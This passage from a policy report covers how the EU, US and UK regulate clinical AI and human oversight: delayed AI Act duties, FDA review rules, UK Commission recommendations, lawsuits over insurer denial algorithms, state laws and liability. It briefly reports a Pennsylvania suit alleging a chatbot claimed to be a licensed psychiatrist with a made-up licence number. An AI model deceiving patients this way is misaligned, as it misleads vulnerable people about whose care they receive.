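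The two laws classify products differently, which leaves some uncertainty. The Commission has consulted on guidelines for deciding what is high-risk. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, is worried about devices that combine AI with fixed rules. An infusion pump might use a fixed rule to limit the dose and AI to predict when the patient will need more. Its manufacturer needs to know whether the Act's requirements apply to the whole pump or only to the AI.

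None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage and health insurance pricing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
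| AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives standards bodies time to work out what "effectively overseen" means in practice, and a vague duty would have been hard to enforce anyway. But it also lets more products avoid the new duties, because a system already on the market when they begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A developer that launches a stroke tool in July 2028 could avoid the duties for years by leaving the design unchanged, even where an improvement would help patients.

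A reform of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 could matter more than the delay. It would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of regulated products, where the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to take the design requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes detailed rules under device law. Article 26, which requires hospitals to assign competent overseers, isn't one of those requirements, so that duty could disappear for devices unless legislators put it somewhere else.

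Manufacturers have a reasonable argument for the proposed move, since device law already requires them to manage risk, test usability and monitor their products. But device law has no equivalent of Article 26, the part of the AI Act that adds most for patients. The proposal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. Otherwise, the Act's duties will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

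### Can doctors review the basis of the software's advice?

US device law gives developers a reason to make oversight possible, because it exempts some decision support software from regulation if a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on meeting this condition recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. It also recommends a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and the results of validation. For each patient, the software should show the facts it used and any that were missing. The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review.

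Some software passes easily. Doctors use a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc to estimate stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes gets two points for her age and one each for her sex, blood pressure and diabetes. If the software displays these four items and the total of five, the doctor can check the sum in seconds and notice if diabetes was included by mistake.

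When a model weighs 200 entries from the patient's record, the doctor can't redo the calculation, even if the developer describes the method, publishes its accuracy and lists the ten entries that counted most. She can judge whether the model is usually right about similar patients, but to tell whether it is right about this one, she has to work out the answer herself, and the software then saves her little effort.

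Nobody knows how many exempt products meet the condition. The developer decides whether its software qualifies and doesn't have to tell the FDA, so the agency has no list of exempt products to inspect. The developer also doesn't have to show that any doctor has caught a mistake by reviewing the stated basis.

Two of the experiments described earlier suggest that stating the basis for advice often isn't enough, because wrong or biased advice misled doctors even when they could read the model's reasoning. Both experiments used language models and invented or written cases, so they don't show how doctors treat a simple risk score in a clinic.

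General-purpose chatbots are the hardest to fit into the exemption. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested two language models in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025) and found that both readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a device. A developer can intend a chatbot to give only reviewable suggestions but can't be sure the chatbot will do so when a doctor describes an emergency.

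The exemption is sound for software whose reasoning a doctor can retrace quickly, but weak for complex models, because few doctors could do the review it depends on. The FDA could improve it by recommending a small test before release. The developer would give 20 doctors a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and report how many of the errors they caught using only the information on the screen.

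### Model information in health records

Another US rule, known as HTI-1 and issued in 2024, covers some of the software that the FDA does not regulate. From 1 January 2025, it required suppliers of certified electronic health record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with the record. Certification by the federal health department is voluntary, but the large suppliers take part because hospitals can lose Medicare income if they don't use certified records.

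The rule lists 31 items that together resemble a model card, including the tool's purpose, uses the developer warns against, the training data, tests for fairness, validation on outside data and plans for updates. The rule applies whether or not the tool is a medical device. Hospitals could have learned from such a card in 2018 that Epic's first sepsis model relied on billing codes to define sepsis, before they switched it on and well before the Michigan team published its results.

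The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum standard. A supplier can offer an inaccurate model as long as it describes the model properly, and for some items, including outside validation, it can state that it has no information. The rule also does less for tools that a hospital buys from another company and connects to its records. A supplier that breaks the rule can lose its certification, but this penalty is so heavy that the department may be slow to impose it over an incomplete card.

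In December 2025, the department proposed removing the model card requirement as part of HTI-5, a wider cut in certification rules. Suppliers remain bound by the requirement until a final rule takes effect. The case for removal is that preparing the cards costs money and busy clinicians are unlikely to read them. That criticism is fair if the cards are meant for doctors to use while seeing patients, but they are more useful to the committee that decides whether to switch a tool on, which has time to read all 31 items. Small hospitals would lose the most, because they can't afford to test a model and have few other ways to learn how it was built.

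### The UK Commission's 44 recommendations

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body with no legal powers. The commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), came out on 10 September. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* divides the report's 44 recommendations into 23 on regulating products throughout their life, 11 on sharing responsibility across the health system, and 10 on trust and transparency.

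Staged authorisation is perhaps the boldest idea. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would go into use under close supervision and tight limits, and get fuller authorisation once it had performed safely with real patients. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission suggests starting with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. WHO's working group proposed similar "AI-ready" institutions, and under either proposal, evidence from well-staffed teaching hospitals may have little bearing on a rural practice.

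The Commission also discussed AI agents that plan and act with limited supervision. Commissioners wanted agents to progress like human professionals and prove themselves on simpler work first, according to minutes quoted in a Health Service Journal report that the UK charity Patient Safety Learning summarises. Utah's pilots take a similar approach, but they reduce physicians' review over time while keeping the task the same.

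Continuous monitoring would replace reliance on a single approval. Manufacturers would report on performance more often and have a defined way to report any decline. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) quotes a recommendation that the MHRA should be able to identify AI devices in use, including their versions. For example, an investigator can't connect strokes missed by a device to a software update without knowing which hospitals had installed it.

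Many developers currently place their own software in the lowest-risk class and register it without an outside assessment, as the maker of the tool behind the false diabetes diagnosis could. The Commission thinks some of these products need more scrutiny. It wants less scrutiny of others, and would confirm that certain low-risk decision support tools aren't devices, according to *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a statement from the technology industry's trade body, techUK.

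For products with several functions, such as a scribe that also suggests diagnoses, regulators would save effort by concentrating on the medical functions. But the functions can depend on each other. If the unregulated part of the scribe leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of the note, the regulated part may suggest penicillin for that patient.

The recommendations on human oversight focus on the conditions clinicians need. Providers would train staff, and contracts between manufacturers and providers would specify who is responsible for each risk control. HTN reports that the Commission wants these contracts so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This directly addresses the moral crumple zone, but whether it works will depend on bargaining power, because a large supplier could use the contract to push responsibility back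 onto a small practice.

### The evidence behind the recommendations

The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and companies. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

| Finding from the call for evidence | Share of respondents |
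|---|---|
| Current rules aren't enough to ensure safety and performance | 73% |
| More needs to be done on post-market surveillance | 65% |
| Current requirements for clinical evidence are insufficient | 61% |
| The legal framework on liability is insufficient or has significant gaps | 77–88%, depending on the group |
| Current rules restrict innovation | Two thirds of industry respondents |

People choose whether to answer a call for evidence, and those content with the rules have less reason to do so. The Commission partly made up for this with nationally representative polling and with workshops for 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Workshop participants ranked accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The workshops can show what the public might think after some reflection, but 78 people are too few to estimate what share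 of the country agrees.

The industry's complaint and the majority's can both be true, because rules can delay good products with repeated applications and still let weak ones through on the developer's word. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare: What The National Commission Has Found* also notes that many clinicians didn't know that the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices, already covers AI devices. Publicizing the scheme would help more with this than new legislation would.

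Most of this evidence concerns what people want from regulation. It is good evidence that the public expects human oversight, but it doesn't show which form prevents the most harm, or whether continuous monitoring would find faults soon enough. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said that the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

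### What acceptance changes in law

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This policy decision introduces no immediate legal changes, according to *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), an account by the law firm Burges Salmon.

| Subject | What the government or MHRA has promised | What would make it binding |
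|---|---|---|
| Planned updates | Draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026 | New regulations, if guidance proves too weak |
| What counts as a device, and in which risk class | Consultation by spring 2027 | Secondary legislation, which the government plans after the consultation |
| Staged authorisation | To explore possible routes | New regulations, probably |
| Enforcement powers | To explore additional powers | New legislation |
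| Telling patients about AI | To keep patients informed when AI is used in their care | A statute, regulation or contract that requires it |
| Redress for patients | The health department will work with the Patient Safety Commissioner | Depends on the scheme they choose |

The Commission's proposals include fines for manufacturers that break the rules. But according to Gowling WLG, the government accepted that the MHRA "should explore" additional powers, which leaves open the possibility of deciding against them. A company that skips its tests still faces the same penalties as it did before the Commission existed.

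Since June 2025, regulations in Great Britain have required medical device manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The MHRA can order a company to comply, suspend sales or recall a device, and a company that disobeys can be prosecuted. These powers apply only to software that counts as a medical device, so they don't cover an AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises.

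A health bill before Parliament would go further on licensing. Arnold & Porter say it would allow a system in which the MHRA, rather than private approved bodies, assesses and licenses devices, including AI devices. Most of the important choices are still to come, because the bill leaves the details to later regulations and a full plan for the reforms, with dates and responsibilities, isn't due until spring 2027. A new cross-system board will meet every three months to oversee the reforms.

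### What product rules leave out

In all three jurisdictions, regulators mainly ask whether a product is safe and effective enough for its intended use. Some legal scholars object that this leaves out the patient, who may want to know about the AI, question it or have a person decide instead. A tool can meet every product rule and still be used in a patient's care in a way she would have refused.

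In breast screening, for example, a programme that adopts the Swedish division of work gives most women one radiologist and an AI score instead of two radiologists. A regulator can decide whether the software is safe enough for this. But device law gives no say to a woman who would rather have two people read her mammogram, even if her reasons are sensible and a second reading would be easy to arrange.

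Barry Solaiman, a health law scholar, answers the objection with his True Lifecycle Approach. Regulators such as the FDA already refer to a product's "total life cycle", but he argues that they focus on the product and neglect the patient. He would build the principles of health care law, such as informed consent, confidentiality and the duty of care, into each phase, from research through approval to use in the clinic. For the stroke tool, this would mean asking whether patients agreed to the use of their scans for training, what the hospital tells new patients, and how someone whose stroke was missed can find out what happened. He uses the Gulf states as a model because several have recently written rules for different phases.

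Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who work on medical ethics, have proposed more specific rights, including a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI and a right to contest an AI diagnosis. To contest a diagnosis, the patient would need to know what data the system used about her, how the system might be biased, how well it performs, and how it and the health professionals divided the work.

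The EU AI Act supports the objection. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, and a right to be told when such a system is being used on them. Both rights cover the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A man can therefore demand an explanation under the Act if his health insurer uses AI to set his premium, but not if the tool missed his stroke. Anyone can complain to the authority that supervises the product, but a complaint doesn't entitle a patient to an answer about his own scan.

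Laws other than product regulation already give patients some protection. Doctors need consent for treatment, data protection law restricts the use of health records, and injured patients can sue. French doctors must also tell patients when they use a device containing AI. But while consent law covers treatment, it rarely requires a doctor to describe every tool she used to reach a diagnosis. A patient who doesn't know that AI was involved can't easily use any of her other rights.

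Another reply is that rights are least useful to the patients who most need protection. Someone having a stroke can't read a leaflet about false alarms, and few healthy people could judge a model's calibration. Product rules protect even patients who never ask a question. This is a strong reason to keep such rules, but not an argument against adding rights for patients who can use them.

The practical objection to a right to refuse AI is the cost of keeping enough staff to work without it. In the Swedish trial, standard reading took 200 readings for every 100 women and AI-supported reading took about 112. If 5 of every 100 women insisted on two readers, the programme would need about four extra readings and keep nearly all of its savings. If 50 did, it would need about 44 extra readings and lose half of its savings. A screening programme could offer the choice and see how many women refuse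 AI. The staff it kept for them could also read scans if the software failed.

Refusing AI makes less sense when the alternative is worse or doesn't exist. A hospital shouldn't have to delay a stroke patient's scan to find a reader who hasn't seen the AI's alert, and nobody can opt out of an outbreak forecast. Telling people about the AI afterwards and giving them a way to request human review would take little effort in nearly every case.

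The UK Commission recommends a proportionate approach to telling patients about AI, which the MHRA calls a "new expectation to be informed", and a public tool for looking up safety incidents involving particular devices. Patients can't enforce an expectation as they could a right, but the government could make it a right in the legislation it is planning.

### Duties, penalties and current status

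| Duty | Who is bound | Who enforces it | Penalty | In force or pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Developers | National authorities, after an independent assessment for devices | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market | Pending: December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for devices |
| EU: assign competent overseers, monitor and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployers | National authorities | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover; each country decides whether to fine public bodies | Pending: same dates; device reform could remove it for devices |
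| EU: monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents | Device manufacturers | National device authorities | Set by each country; withdrawal or recall | In force under device law |
| US: obtain FDA clearance or approval where the device needs it | Developers of device software | FDA | Seizure, injunction | In force |
| US: let professionals review the basis for recommendations | Developers that want their decision support software to stay outside device law | FDA | The software becomes subject to device law | In force; the guidance explaining it is non-binding |
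| US: disclose information about predictive tools | Suppliers of certified health records | Federal health department | Loss of certification | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 |
| Great Britain: monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents | Device manufacturers | MHRA | Orders to comply, suspension, recall, prosecution | In force since June 2025 |
| UK: staged authorisation and continuous monitoring of AI devices | Device manufacturers | MHRA | None yet; fines recommended | Accepted in October 2026, not enacted |
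| UK: tell patients when AI is used in their care | Healthcare organisations | Nobody yet | None | Accepted in October 2026, not enacted |

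## Duties on hospitals and insurers, and liability for harm

Hospitals and insurers that use AI tools must also follow laws other than product regulation. The clearest of these apply to health insurers in the United States, where human review of coverage decisions has gone from a request to a legal duty.

### Medicare Advantage and California's SB 1120

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government pays to insure people over 65 or disabled people. Since January 2024, these plans have had to consider the individual patient's history, physician recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary, according to a February 2024 memo from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. A physician or other appropriate professional must also review any refusal on medical grounds, as Whiteford's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior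 Authorizations* explains.

The memo applies this to post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate post-acute care ...", CMS writes in a passage quoted in AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule*. Someone has to reassess the patient before the plan sends a notice ending payment. AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals, quotes another passage, in which CMS says an algorithm would not comply if it decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own records.

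Suppose software predicts, based on similar patients' stays, that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing facility. If she still can't get out of bed unaided on day 17, the plan can't use the prediction as grounds to stop paying. The memo is guidance, but the regulations behind it are binding, and CMS can fine a plan, stop it from enrolling new members or end its contract.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates the software more directly. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The tool may not base its output solely on group data, and regulators may inspect it. The state's Department of Insurance and Department of Managed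 Health Care enforce the law, and the latter can fine health plans. A plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

SB 1120 doesn't protect everyone in California, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Federal law also stops states from regulating plans in which an employer pays the claims itself, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

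### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers. His estate and other plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

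The complaint alleges that patients won about 90 per cent of appeals but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't establish the tool's error rate, though press reports often present it that way. The reversals are still a good reason to audit a random sample of denials.

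The case against UnitedHealth is about whether the company followed its own coverage documents, a narrower question than the publicity suggests. Those documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In February 2025, the judge ruled that federal law barred several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but he let those for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith continue. A company spokesperson told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the AI tool isn't used to make coverage determinations, and no court has decided who is right.

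An insurer can weaken a duty based on a contract by promising less in the next year's documents. If it did, Medicare's rules would still require professional review, but patients would lose the argument that has allowed this lawsuit to continue.

The plaintiffs have at least obtained information that no voluntary guidance would have forced UnitedHealth to disclose. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on:

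- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- the savings the company expected on post-acute claims when it bought naviHealth;
- the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board, including the members' names.

UnitedHealth may withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs will therefore find it hard to test the tool's predictions, but they could still learn whether managers pressed staff to follow them.

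The documents about staff may matter most. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that staff could be disciplined for missing it. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of about five hours. A coordinator under that target could be trained and formally authorised to disagree with the tool and still rarely do so, like the Robodebt staff whose managers pressed for volume.

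The court also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong.

The parties are still gathering evidence, and no court has certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. In May 2026, Elkins set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may slip, because on 1 September she gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose other new dates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). She also let the company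 add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits that would effectively change rates set under federal regulation.

### When a person approves denials in seconds

Cigna, another large insurer, uses a system called PxDx to identify claims for treatments that don't match preset criteria. In a California lawsuit, plaintiffs allege that its doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours. Reviewing each request for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for those two months.

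Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its plans promised, because a doctor approved each denial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that a promise that a medical director will decide can't mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also considered a California rule, older than SB 1120, that lets only licensed professionals make medical denials. He wrote that, on the facts alleged, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial can't even oversee the algorithm.

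At this stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six plaintiffs lost the right to sue over the use of PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that it hadn't processed their claims. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the remaining plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million members. Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027.

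The ruling establishes that a signature isn't enough but doesn't define what would be. A minimum review time would be a poor test because some refusals are simple. If a clinic bills for the same scan twice, a reviewer can see the mistake in seconds. But if the software rejects a scan because the diagnosis code doesn't match, the reason for the scan may be in the doctor's notes, and a reviewer who doesn't open them will miss it.

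A better test would be based on what the reviewer looked at and whether she could have reached a different answer. Insurers could record whether she opened the file and how often she reversed the software's suggestion. Each month, an outside doctor could review 200 randomly chosen denials, including those nobody appealed. If the doctor would have approved 40 of them, the insurer's review is failing, no matter how long its reviewers spend on each case.

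Legislators have mostly chosen weaker wording. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota passed laws in 2026 that stop insurers from relying solely on AI to refuse care, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). An insurer could argue that one click by a doctor means it didn't rely solely on AI. That argument is harder to make under California's law, which lists what the professional must consider.

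Since January 2026, the federal Medicare programme has used private contractors with AI tools to review requests for certain treatments in six states, under a model called WISeR. Clinicians take part in the reviews, but the contractors earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. CMS has found that one contractor did not comply with a 72-hour limit on decisions. A Senate attempt to repeal WISeR failed in July.

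### State laws on disclosure, review and therapy

States have also regulated what doctors and hospitals do with AI. Manatt Health counted more than 280 health AI bills introduced in 2026. Governors had signed 33 of them by about late July. The four laws below predate those bills and show the main approaches.

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (January 2025) | A message about a patient's clinical information that generative AI wrote must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it | Facility licensing authorities; medical boards | Licensing sanctions |
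| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must tell patients and review all records created with it, to medical board standards | Attorney general; licensing agencies | $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one; discipline |
| Texas HB 149 (January 2026) | A provider must tell patients that it uses AI in their care by the day care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | Attorney general | $10,000–$12,000 if the violation is curable and the provider doesn't cure it within 60 days; up to $200,000 if it isn't curable |
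| Illinois HB 1806 (August 2025) | AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy; a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation |

SB 1188 comes closest to requiring the kind of oversight WHO asks for. A doctor who signs AI-drafted diagnostic records without reading them breaks the law even if nobody is hurt. But the attorney general would have to find out about the violation, and the record looks the same whether or not the doctor read it.

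AB 3030 requires AI-written messages to patients to carry a disclaimer or be reviewed by a person. For example, a clinic can send a message about a test result with a disclaimer, or have a nurse read it and send it without one. This gives clinics a reason to review messages, but also a reason to count a quick glance as a review. A patient who gets a message without a disclaimer can't tell how carefully anyone read it.

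Mintz's *From Innovation to Regulation* notes that Illinois's law still allows AI to handle appointments and, with a professional's oversight and the patient's consent, to prepare records. Colorado and Maine passed laws in 2026 that draw heavily on the Illinois law. All three laws restrict therapists more easily than they restrict general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for similar conversations without a therapist.

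In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under an older law against practising medicine without a licence, alleging that one of the company's chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The state argues that the company itself broke this law, so the state doesn't have to prove that the chatbot injured anyone. No court has ruled on this.

### Federal pressure on the states

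President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to publish a list of them by 11 March 2026. The White House also released a legislative framework that month, in which it asked Congress to override burdensome state laws. Neither document repeals any state law, because a president can't do that by order. A court would have to strike the law down or Congress would have to pre-empt it.

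By late July, the Commerce Department hadn't published its list, according to Manatt Health, and the task force had taken one action. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the suit. A federal court suspended enforcement three days later. In May, Colorado replaced the law.

Colorado's original law would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to manage risks and assess the impact of high-risk systems. The new law dropped these oversight duties before hospitals had to comply with them. It also exempts FDA-regulated devices and most activities of health care organisations that federal privacy law covers.

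Federal pressure probably contributed to the replacement of Colorado's law but wasn't the only cause. The governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and the group that drafted the replacement began work two months before the executive order.

Congress could go further than the executive order. Two House members released a draft bill in June that would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use of AI. Most health laws on AI concern its use, so a rule that doctors must review AI-drafted records would still apply. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by the time of Manatt Health's review. For now, the executive order may matter mainly because state legislators want to avoid lawsuits.

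### The Texas settlement over accuracy claims

Consumer-protection law can apply to an AI company even where no AI law does, because it prohibits misleading claims about any product. The Texas attorney general used it against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, implying that its summaries almost never contained serious fabrications.

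The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Such a low rate is very hard to support with evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, the checks would take 25,000 hours.

The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but accepted conditions for five years:

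- If it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor verify the claim.
- It may not mislead customers about how accurate its products are or how it tested them.
- It must tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses, along with the products' limitations, training data and intended purpose.

The last condition is close to what the WHO and ITU working group asks developers to "consider" disclosing, and the settlement makes it enforceable against one company. A hospital could use the information to decide which summaries need the closest review, but the settlement doesn't require hospitals to do so.

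Consumer-protection law is of limited use against a company that makes no claims about accuracy, because the company has nothing to retract. A stricter approach to advertising might lead some suppliers to publish fewer accuracy figures.

Insurance fraud law can apply to users of AI in a similar way. Under the federal False Claims Act, the government can recover money from a provider that knowingly submits false bills. If an ambient scribe records an examination that never took place and the clinic knowingly bills Medicare for it, the clinic could be liable. Mintz expects more cases of this kind but says government enforcement is still at an early stage.

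### Guidance as evidence of negligence

An injured patient who sues a doctor or hospital for negligence generally has to show that the defendant fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same situation. Non-binding guidance can help establish that standard.

*Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) concerned a student who lost his leg after a hospital treated his fracture badly. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what the hospital should have done, though none of them was conclusive by itself. By the same reasoning, a patient's lawyer could cite the Joint Commission's AI guidance even though certification is voluntary. If most hospitals test an AI tool locally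 before using it, a hospital that doesn't will find it harder to defend skipping the test.

The hospital's own policy can also count against it. If it promises that a radiologist will check every stroke alert within ten minutes but has nobody on duty at night, the promise makes the failure easy to prove. Some lawyers will therefore advise hospitals to write vague policies, but these are bad for oversight, and a policy the hospital can follow would protect it better.

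AI complicates the position of the individual doctor, because a patient can blame her for following it or for ignoring it.

| | Doctor follows the tool | Doctor rejects the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | The patient gets the right care | The patient may be harmed, and her lawyer asks why the doctor ignored a warning |
| Tool is wrong | The patient may be harmed, and her lawyer asks why the doctor didn't check | The patient avoids the harm |

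A court should judge whether the doctor acted reasonably on the information she had, not whether the software later proved right. But hindsight is hard to avoid. A radiologist who missed a faint stroke might once have argued that any competent colleague could have missed it. That argument sounds much weaker if the software's log shows that she dismissed an alert on the same scan, even if 50 of her last 60 alerts were false.

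Doctors who fear liability may accept every alert, because following the software feels safer than overriding it. Liability would then encourage the deference that human oversight is supposed to prevent. Recording a short reason for each rejected alert would help, because a court could then judge the doctor's reasoning as well as the outcome.

State legislators have proposed different liability rules. Missouri's SB 1598 would extend malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI. California's AB 2575 would stop developers and deployers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the output. The California bill better addresses the moral crumple zone, though a clinician could still be liable for her own carelessness. Manatt Health found that none of the about 20 state bills on AI liability introduced in 2026 had passed.

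### How Europe and the UK divide responsibility

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states have to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable if a defect causes injury, even if it took every reasonable care. The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

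- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once the EU AI Act's design duties apply, a missing stop button could help a patient prove her case.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely.
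- A manufacturer stays responsible for defects that arise from software updates within its control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

If a doctor's mistake also contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation and has to seek a share from the doctor or hospital afterwards. The directive doesn't cover the doctor's own negligence, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier but withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal leaves a gap in many countries, since few European governments told WHO they had liability standards for health AI.

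England and Wales have no equivalent of the new directive. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how existing law applies to new technology, consulted in early 2026 on a legal statement about harm caused by AI. The statement isn't binding, but courts may find it persuasive. Its starting point is that an AI system has no legal personality and so can't be liable. People and organisations are responsible instead, under the ordinary rules of contract and negligence. A professional who uses AI still has to use reasonable skill and care, and could in principle be negligent for failing to use a tool that competent colleagues rely on.

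A patient in England who sues a developer will usually have to prove carelessness. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it is uncertain whether this covers software supplied without a physical product. Proving carelessness may require expert evidence, which few patients can afford, on how the developer trained and tested its model.

### Who pays for a wrong prescription?

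Suppose the blood thinner in the earlier ambient scribe example is warfarin. The patient stopped taking it in March and told her GP, but the scribe still lists it, and the GP signs the note after 20 seconds. Two weeks later, a colleague relies on the note and issues a new prescription. The patient assumes the practice has a reason, takes the pills and has a serious bleed that costs her £100,000 in lost earnings and care.

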